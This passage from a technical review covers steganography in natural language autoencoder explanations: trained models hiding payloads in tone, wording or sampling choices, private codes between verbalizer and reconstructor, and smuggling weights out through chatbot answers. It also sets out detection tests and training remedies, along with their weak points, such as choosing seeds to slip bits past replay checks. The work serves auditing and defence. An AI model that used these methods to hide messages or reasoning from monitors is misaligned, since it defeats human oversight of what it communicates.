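A code that anyone can read produces no gap in accuracy between the trained model and an untrained one. In another experiment, the applicant's nationality determined the right decision on a loan application. A model learned to summarise the applications in a positive or negative tone depending on nationality, without naming it. The trained model and the untrained comparison model both predicted the decision from the summary with about 88% accuracy, so the tone revealed the decision to both, even though training had rewarded the model for encoding information.

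### The choice of reader and task

A gap can also mean that the comparison reader is less capable. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the signal, Z, is 0 or 1 plus random noise. A reader who applies the best cut-off is right 69% of the time, while one who always answers 1 is right half the time. The gap is 19 percentage points, even though the signal contains no code.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. The gap was negative when little or none of the text was in cipher. The weaker Qwen2.5-3B gained more from the reasoning than the 14B receiver did, because it had done worse on the problems without that reasoning.

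When Qwen comparison readers had to use more tokens thinking about the coin puzzles, they also worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank. On cipher text from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 readers had a smaller gap than the more capable GPT-5 readers, possibly because models from the same family share habits that help them decode each other's text. An independent reconstructor built from the same base model as the verbalizer might likewise understand part of a private code, which would make the measured gap too small.

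Nobody can test every reader in a group, so Anwar and colleagues estimate the best scores by prompting. The measured gap is too large if a better prompt would have helped the comparison reader, and too small if it would have helped the receiver.

The gap depends just as much on the choice of task. The cipher in these experiments changes letters but not digits, so when the researchers left the numbers in the mathematics reasoning as digits, the comparison reader could still find the answer and the gap was close to zero. The researchers had also inserted remarks about being under evaluation into some of the same texts. When the task was to detect these remarks, the gap rose sharply as more words were in cipher.

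A payload that has nothing to do with the task leaves no gap. Anwar and colleagues use a watermark as their example, because knowing which company's model wrote a text doesn't help anyone solve the problem in it. They also prove that for any finite list of tasks, some payload produces no gap on any of them. Adding tasks helps, because each new task can only reduce the set of payloads that produce no gap.

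### Comparing reconstructors

For an NLA, the natural receiver is the jointly trained reconstructor, because it is the most likely to have learned a private code. The comparison reader can be an independent reconstructor, built from the same base model and trained for as long on descriptions from another source. Both reconstructors try to rebuild the activation from the explanation. A guess made without an explanation has an FVE of at most 0, so each reconstructor's FVE measures how much information it can use from the explanations.

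If the joint reconstructor reaches an FVE of 0.75 on a set of explanations and the independent one reaches 0.60, the gap is 0.15 and the normalised gap is 0.20 (0.15/0.75). A fifth of the variance that the joint reconstructor recovers therefore depends on its having trained with the verbalizer.

Some of the joint reconstructor's advantage might come from familiarity with the style, because it has seen many more explanations of this kind. An auditor could train the independent reconstructor on explanations from a separate training run of the same NLA recipe. These would have much the same style, but a private code would probably differ between runs. The auditor should also test both reconstructors on plain descriptions that neither has seen. If they score about the same on these, the independent one isn't simply worse.

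*Train the Model, Not the Reader* compared the reconstructors' scores in synthetic settings, using the adjusted cosine r̃ instead of the FVE. The scores differed by 0.17 to 0.38 in standard training, which is large given that the joint reconstructors scored 0.71 to 0.86. They differed by only about 0.003 when training the target model had prevented private codes.

An independent reconstructor is a poor stand-in for a human auditor because it may pick up statistical patterns that no person would notice, and information in those patterns wouldn't count towards the gap. Anwar and colleagues suggest using people, or models that read like people, as the comparison when the goal is human oversight. A person can't write down 4,096 numbers, so the task would have to change. For example, both readers could match each explanation to one of 1,024 source passages. The reconstructor would choose the passage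 whose activation was closest to its estimate, and a person or judge model would choose by reading. A perfect match takes ten bits of information, so the test would show how many of those bits only the reconstructor can use.

None of these comparisons would find a typical outside payload. To measure a gap, the auditor needs a receiver to test, and the message may be intended for someone the auditor doesn't know about.

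### Does a hidden message make a text more complex?

A test that needed only the text would avoid this problem. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) argues that a hidden message must make a text more complex. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always need a program of about a million bits.

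Suppose that someone rewrites a text M₁ as M₂, keeping its meaning and hiding a payload P in it. Shportko's bound is

K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length of the two texts and the last term is a comparatively small correction. The argument is that M₂ contains enough information to recover both the original text and the payload. A program that prints M₂ therefore needs only a small addition to print both. If they have nothing to do with each other, the program can't be much shorter than the shortest programs for M₁ and P put together.

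The weak point is the claim that M₂ determines M₁. A reader of a rewritten text can usually recover the original's meaning, but not its exact words. Shportko counts two texts as having the same meaning if a short program can print either of them given some description S. But S could contain both texts, and then M₂ alone need not be enough to recover M₁. Any S that determines M₂ also determines the payload, which is hard to reconcile with the payload being separate from the meaning. The bound holds if we assume directly that the original can be recovered from the new text.

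Even then, the bound is consistent with perfectly secure steganography. In the invented budget, an ordinary explanation has about 225 bits of information about the activation and 225 bits of random choices, so its complexity is about 450 bits on average. A 200-bit message that looks random can replace 200 of the random bits, and the explanation's complexity stays at about 450 bits.

If M₁ is a version of the explanation with every free choice fixed in advance, its complexity is about 225 bits. Under the bound, adding a 200-bit payload must raise this to at least about 425 bits, and the actual figure of 450 satisfies it. The text with the payload is more complex than M₁, but the auditor is comparing it with ordinary explanations, which already contain just as much randomness.

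No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Shportko uses a substitute called Binoculars, which is based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity under one model with a second perplexity calculated from a pair of related models. In 300 samples, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote sentences from a novel so that each hinted at one of eight colours, which encodes three bits per sentence. The encoded texts had an average score of 1.65, and paraphrases of them averaged 1.34. In a paired t-test (t = 5.11), a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

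This result supports the theory less than it seems to, because the test compares encoded texts with their paraphrases instead of with the original sentences. A language model's paraphrase may be more predictable than the text it rewrites even if that text contained no payload. The paraphrases also kept much of the payload, since a decoder still identified 54.8% of the colours, compared with 12.5% by guessing.

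The test would also be unreliable for a single text. Only 63.3% of the pairs changed in the predicted direction, and the average change was about 0.3 standard deviations (5.11/√300). An auditor would need many pairs to detect it.

Tests that use the sender's own model can be more sensitive. In *STEALTH* (2026), such tests detected a deliberately crude encoder but found nothing in text from the paper's main scheme, which is designed to be undetectable. The negative result is more informative because the tests did find a real flaw in the crude encoder.

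### Planting a payload of known size

To check any test, an auditor can copy clean explanations, hide a message of known length in each copy, and confirm that a decoder can recover it. Running the test on the clean explanations gives its false alarm rate, and running it on the altered copies gives its detection rate. Repeating this with shorter messages shows the shortest message that the test can reliably detect.

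In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) planted three kinds of payload in copies of the same 104 chatbot responses, which were about 64 or 256 tokens long. Their detector combined a scanner for invisible characters with 17 features, mostly based on the probabilities two language models assigned to the text. They set the threshold to target a 1% false-alarm rate. The last column below gives the probability that a response with a payload scores higher than a clean one, where 50% is chance.

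| Payload | Size | Responses flagged | Scored above a clean response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choices | 1 bit per token | 51 of 104 | 99% |
| Synonyms | 1 to 4 bits | 1 of 104 | 73% |
| Invisible characters | 8 bits | 104 of 104 | 100% |
| None | 0 bits | 1 of 104 | – |

The detector flagged responses with synonym payloads no more often than clean ones. At this threshold, an auditor can't use a negative result to judge whether a response hides a few bits in its synonyms. An auditor couldn't see this from the detector's overall score, which was 90% for all the payloads together.

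An auditor could detect payloads more reliably by averaging the detector's scores over many responses. If the scores were roughly normal, 73% would correspond to an average difference of about 0.85 standard deviations between responses with synonym payloads and clean ones. Over 25 responses that all contained such a payload, the average difference would be more than four standard errors. The auditor would need a good sample of clean responses for comparison, and a sender who used the code only occasionally would be harder to catch.

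To compare paraphrasing with the steganographic gap, Anwar and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-30B to hide a one-bit payload, the applicant's nationality, in a loan summary and to use it when deciding on the loan. The best possible accuracy without that bit was about 70%, and every decoder reached 100% with it before paraphrasing. The gap in the table compares these decoders with a reader trained on ordinary summaries.

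| Where the bit was | Accuracy after light paraphrase | Accuracy after heavy paraphrase | Gap before paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Neutral or sceptical assessment | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
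| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

The gap revealed all six codes, while the light paraphrase fully removed only one. The heavy paraphrase disrupted the four codes in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses.

This was an easy test of the gap as a measure, because the researchers knew which task the payload affected and had a decoder for every code. The gap also didn't reliably reflect the size of the payload, which was always one bit. With the headings code, the comparison reader did badly partly because the summaries were in an unfamiliar format. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote them in its own style, which would shrink the gap from 52 points to about 35. With the sceptical assessments, the gap stayed large because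 the summaries contained invented concerns that only the receiver had learned to ignore.

For an NLA, an auditor could plant an outside payload by replacing the sampler's random numbers with a message. Tests based on the FVE should not detect it, and a detection would suggest a fault in the test or the encoder. To plant an activation payload, the auditor could train the verbalizer to choose between synonyms according to a known property of the activation, then train the reconstructor on the verbalizer's output. This would show how much one hidden bit changes the FVE and whether paraphrasing reveals it. However, Anwar and colleagues note that codes from reinforcement learning may be noisier and easier for a paraphraser to damage than planted ones, so a test that detects planted payloads may not detect these codes.

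The table lists the main tests and the payloads each could detect in an NLA's explanations.

| Test | Activation payload | Outside payload |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the text and compare the FVE | If it is in the wording and the reconstructor uses it | No |
| Change one claim and compare the FVE | If that claim carries it and the reconstructor uses it | No |
| Compare joint and independent reconstructors | If only the joint reconstructor can use it | No |
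| Measure the gap on another task | If it helps with the task | If it helps with the task and the auditor has a reader who can decode it |
| Measure the KL divergence from the warm-started verbalizer | If it developed after the warm start | If it changes the probabilities that the verbalizer computes |
| Check the tokens against the verbalizer's own probabilities | No, because the probabilities already reflect it | If the sampler makes some tokens too common |
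| Measure perplexity with an unrelated model | If it makes the wording unusual | If it makes the wording unusual |
| Scan for invisible characters | If it uses them | If it uses them |

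## How can the slack be reduced, and at what cost?

None of these tests can rule out an outside payload, so it may be easier to reduce the capacity available to carry one. In the invented budget, an explanation has 450 bits: 100 that the score requires, 125 of other information about the activation, and 225 of sampling entropy. Each remedy shrinks a different part, and most also remove some useful description.

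### Shorter explanations

Shortening an explanation reduces the slack because total capacity falls while the required information stays the same. At 3 bits per token, cutting the length from 150 tokens to 75 would lower the total from 450 bits to 225. If the shorter text could still carry the 100 required bits, the slack would fall from 350 bits to 125, a reduction of almost two thirds.

A tight limit also creates a training incentive to drop whatever doesn't help reconstruction, as happened to the Carthage sentence in the initialisation study, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*.

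But a tight limit may also encourage activation payloads. If the reconstructor decodes "inquires" as a sign that a question is polite, the verbalizer can convey the politeness without using a separate token, which helps more when tokens are scarce. Nobody appears to have tested whether private codes become more common as explanations get shorter.

How much a shorter explanation hurts the reader depends on what the verbalizer cuts. Bazzani and Mossing reached an FVE of about 0.8 with 150 tokens, so explanations probably don't need the 500 tokens of the original NLAs to reach that score. But in explanations with three paragraphs, the reconstructor relies mostly on the last one, which describes the final token. Under a stricter token limit, a verbalizer would probably keep that paragraph and cut the description of the general theme, which an auditor may care about more.

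### Replaying the random choices

Setting a verbalizer to always pick the most probable token would, in theory, eliminate its sampling entropy. But someone who controls the sampling code can ignore the setting, so an auditor has to check that the program actually picked those tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues designed such a check for a different threat, an attacker who controls a company's servers and smuggles out a model's weights in ordinary chatbot answers. Their method keeps random sampling but fixes the seed, the number from which a program generates all its other random numbers. One common way to sample is to draw a random number gᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary and pick the token with the largest value of

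log pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for the token. If the gᵢ come from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly its own probability. Once the seed is fixed, so are the gᵢ, and only one token can win.

The company logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the logs, recomputes the probabilities, regenerates the random numbers and checks whether each token should have been chosen. Because the server can check a finished text in one pass instead of generating it token by token, it uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently for short texts.

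In practice, the replay doesn't match perfectly. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order depends on how many requests a server is handling at once. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that this leaves about 2% of tokens undetermined.

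Their check therefore estimates how likely each token was to win, given small numerical errors. It labels a token that was unlikely to win as suspicious if it is among the model's top few candidates, and as dangerous otherwise. To avoid detection, an attacker must choose tokens that the check would accept. If it would accept n tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log₂ n bits there, and none if n is 1.

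Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on answers to 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with each answer up to 500 tokens long. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity. An attacker who could have sent out a one-terabyte model in about a day would now need more than 200 days.

A token can carry at most about 17 bits. If the 0.5% is a share of that maximum, a 150-token explanation could still hide up to 13 bits. A rougher estimate, with two acceptable choices at 2% of positions, gives three bits. Both figures are far below the 225 bits of sampling entropy in the invented budget, but Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker may find prompts with more near-ties.

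The false-positive rate is less clear because the paper's abstract puts it below 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The difference could matter a lot because the check classifies individual tokens. If errors were independent, a rate of 1% per token would flag at least one token in 78% of clean 150-token explanations, while 0.01% would do so in only 1.5%.

For an NLA, the log would also have to contain the exact activation, and the auditor would have to choose the seed. If the sender chose the seed, it could try about a thousand and keep whichever explanation encoded the right message. That would let it send nearly ten bits, and every token would still pass the check.

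Fixing the seed does little harm to the description, because the result is still an ordinary sample. The auditor can also choose several seeds in advance and compare the results. If the verbalizer names a different university each time, the name is probably a guess. Always picking the most probable token would hide this, since the same name would appear every time.

The main limit of replay is that it checks only whether the program ran the model correctly. Rinberg and colleagues say their method offers no defence when revealing its weights is the model's intended behaviour. Similarly, if someone had trained the verbalizer to write a payload, the trusted copy would assign the same probabilities and confirm every token. Replay doesn't catch private codes either, because they are part of the verbalizer's normal behaviour. In the bit budget, it addresses only the 225 bits of sampling entropy.

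### Paraphrasing before reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations only to test NLAs they had already trained. Other people have suggested paraphrasing every explanation during training, before the reconstructor receives it. If z′ is the paraphrase of explanation z, the reward becomes

r = −‖h − ĥ(z′)‖²

A pattern in the wording could then raise the reward only if it survived the paraphraser. This would discourage activation payloads in the wording, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the sampling entropy, so the original text could still carry an outside payload. To block that too, auditors would have to read the paraphrase instead of the original.

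No published results seem to exist for an NLA trained this way. A run like Bazzani and Mossing's would need about a million paraphrases. The NLA would probably also lose some reconstruction accuracy. In Dingeto's tests on the released Qwen NLA, paraphrasing the explanations lowered the adjusted cosine r̃ from 0.84 to 0.75, and replacing individual words with synonyms lowered it to 0.70. That reconstructor had not been trained on reworded text, so one that had might do better.

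The loss to readers may matter more. Anwar and colleagues gave a model 2,000 loan summaries that contained no hidden code and asked it to predict the decisions. The model was less accurate when the summaries had been heavily paraphrased, which replaced specific facts with vague language. The lost facts included high expenses and negative cash flow, which are reasons to reject a loan, so the model predicted acceptance too often.

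Paraphrasing would also leave the best-documented private codes intact. In the synthetic stories, the verbalizer wrote "paint" about a character who juggled, and the reconstructor used the word to infer something else. A faithful paraphrase would still mention painting, so the reconstructor could still make that inference.

### Reconstructors that cannot learn the code

A private code works only if the reconstructor has learned it, so another approach is to change which reconstructor is used to compute the reward. One option is to freeze the reconstructor after the warm start. The verbalizer could still exploit any odd associations the frozen model already had, but the two models could no longer develop new ones together.

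Lek and colleagues used a frozen reconstructor only to monitor training. Training with a frozen one would probably have a real drawback, because the jointly trained reconstructor may have improved partly by learning legitimate new descriptions, which would get less credit under a frozen one.

Lek and colleagues did use a milder version when training Flow-NLA. The reconstructor that gave the reward was a running average, with 99% of its previous weights and 1% of the current weights after each update. A new convention would therefore earn its full reward only after roughly a hundred updates. They did this to keep the reward stable and didn't test its effect on codes.

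The benefit of using several reconstructors, or of replacing the reconstructor from time to time, depends on what they train on. Reconstructors that all train on the same verbalizer's explanations can all learn the same code, and so can a replacement. To avoid this, they would have to train on descriptions from another source. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* used such independent reconstructors, but only to audit explanations. Nobody appears to have published an NLA whose training reward came from an independent reconstructor.

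An independent reconstructor would remove most of the reward for a code that only the original pair shared. It would also penalise useful expressions missing from its training data, which would limit what the verbalizer could learn to describe. Like the other changes to the reconstructor, it would not prevent a message that doesn't affect reconstruction.

### Rewarding individual claims

Much of the slack is in details that don't affect the score, so one could try to reduce it by rewarding the verbalizer for details that do. Dingeto tried two versions of this on the released Qwen NLA. One trained the verbalizer on its own best-scoring explanations, and the other used reinforcement learning. Both gave a higher reward when changing a clause made the reconstruction worse.

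The reward rose, but a separate audit of individual claims found no real improvement. At the middle threshold, 2.1% of the original NLA's specific claims were grounded, compared with 2.5% after the first kind of training and 2.0% after the second. These differences are well within the margin of error. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

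Choosing among finished explanations didn't help much either. When a judge that could check the truth picked the best of five explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because the samples rarely included an accurate one.

An NLA's reward could instead include a check against the source text. Lek and colleagues point out that this would bias explanations away from information that only the activation can provide. For example, a claim that the model suspects a test may be true and important even if nothing in the text supports it.

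### Rewarding the whole distribution

Flow-NLA is the remedy with the best results on full-sized models. Lek and colleagues developed it because ordinary reconstruction does not reward information that leaves the average compatible activation unchanged. It keeps the KL penalty and the verbalizer's usual warm start, but gives the reconstructor a different task.

The training program first rescales the activation to give x, then mixes it with random noise ε:

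x_t = a x + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor receives this noisy copy, the noise level and the explanation, and estimates the noise. (Its network outputs an estimate of aε − bx, from which the program calculates the noise estimate ε̂.) Knowing the noise would reveal the activation, so a good explanation helps with one as much as with the other. The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

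R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, where the copy is almost pure noise, to 8, where it is almost clean.

Moderate noise levels matter most. An almost clean copy reveals the activation regardless of the explanation, while with pure noise the reconstructor can only predict the average, as in an ordinary NLA. At moderate noise, the copy suggests a few candidates and the explanation can rule some of them out. On Qwen2.5-7B, about 96% of the variation in reward between competing explanations came from values of λ between −4 and 4.

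Lek and colleagues illustrate this with the activation that can point east, west, north or south. The true direction is east, but the noisy copy lies about halfway between east and north. By Bayes' rule, the probability of east is about 51%. The explanation "east or west" raises that probability to about 96% and so earns a reward.

The table compares ordinary NLAs with Flow-NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained on the same three models.

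| Model | Method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Tokens in such claims | Writing defects per explanation | Text properties answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
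| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The Flow-NLAs' explanations contained less made-up content and were better written on all three models, and they remained about as useful. The judge picked the true continuation of a text less often for Qwen and Apertus, by a point or less. Predictions of whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got worse by two points for Qwen and four for Apertus, and improved by about two for Gemma.

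This is a clear improvement, but most claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues caution that they ran the models differently, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the new objective alone.

The effect on hidden information is harder to predict. Flow-NLA rewards more kinds of information about the activation, which encourages the use of capacity that ordinary reconstruction would leave idle. But the reward doesn't depend on who can read the information. If the choice between "asks" and "inquires" helps the reconstructor remove noise, it is rewarded as much as a plain statement about politeness would be, so the new objective could reward some activation payloads that the old one ignored. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording, and they report no comparison with an independent reconstructor that would reveal a private code.

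### Training the target model

All these remedies leave the target model alone. Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target so that chosen information is easy to find in its activations. During training, simple linear classifiers called heads try to read the information from an activation, and the target learns to make this possible while it learns to predict text:

minimise L_LM(θ) + w L_φ(h(θ), y)

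L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss of the target, whose weights are θ. L_φ is the error when the heads, whose weights are φ, predict the chosen content y from the activation h. The number w sets how much that error counts. Dingeto measures success with new probes trained afterwards, in case training has produced an encoding specific to the target and those heads.

Private codes, which had appeared in every standard run in the synthetic settings, appeared in none of the five runs with RECAP. The new probes recovered the chosen details every time, and verbalizers trained on these targets stated them correctly almost every time. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

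The story about Mia shows that RECAP can remove the need for a private code without removing the slack. With RECAP, the explanation correctly placed her in a forest with a compass instead of a market with a mirror, and changing her name, the place or the object lowered r̃ by more than 0.3. The explanation also included an acorn where the story had a bead, but changing the acorn had no effect. That false detail was no longer part of a code, but it was still a free choice among eight words, which could carry three bits of an outside payload.

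RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M. The chosen content was mainly whether each of a set of common words had occurred in the recent text. The table shows the cost and the probability that a new probe ranks a case where a word occurred above one where it did not (50% is chance). The balanced version of the loss keeps the heads from scoring well by always predicting that a rare word is absent.

| Words chosen | Loss used for the heads | Increase in language-modelling loss | Ranked correctly |
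|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77–80% |
| 8 | Simple, w = 1 | 0.047 nats | 100% |
| 64 | Simple, w = 1 | 0.064 nats | 95–97% |
| 64 | Balanced, w = 0.1 | 0.010 nats | 97–99% |
| 512 | Balanced, w = 1 | 0.14–0.20 nats | 97–99% |

An increase of 0.010 nats, with a 95% interval that includes zero, raises perplexity by about 1%. With a list of 512 words, perplexity rises by 15% to 22%, which is a large increase for a list that covers only a small part of a language's vocabulary.

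The improvement only partly carried over to the explanations. With 64 words, 44% of the words the verbalizer named had occurred, compared with 6% without RECAP. But the share of words that affected the reconstruction still exceeded the share that were true by 33 percentage points, down from 42. If private codes caused that gap, RECAP didn't remove them. Larger reconstructors, a direct reward for truth and several other changes failed to make the verbalizer state everything a probe could find.

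Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto continued training without the heads. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP can't help with a model whose weights are already fixed, and it gave no advantage on words outside the chosen set.

A more obvious way to involve the target is to train it to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions. Dingeto tried this too. The model still predicted text as well as before, but the training removed information that probes could previously read. This kind of training can make a reconstruction score look better by leaving less information in the activations to describe.

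### The value of free choice

RECAP makes it possible to skip the text entirely and use probes that each detect whether a particular word occurred. Sixty-four such probes give at most 64 bits and leave no room for choosing synonyms or inventing details. An auditor can measure how often each probe is right. A verbalizer limited to a fixed list of statements would be nearly as easy to check, and replay could confirm that it had picked the right ones.

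But auditors often don't know beforehand what to put on the list. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read its NLA explanations and found that the model seemed to have taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it answered. This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They write that it is hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation. A fixed list could have revealed it only if somebody had thought to include the user's native language.
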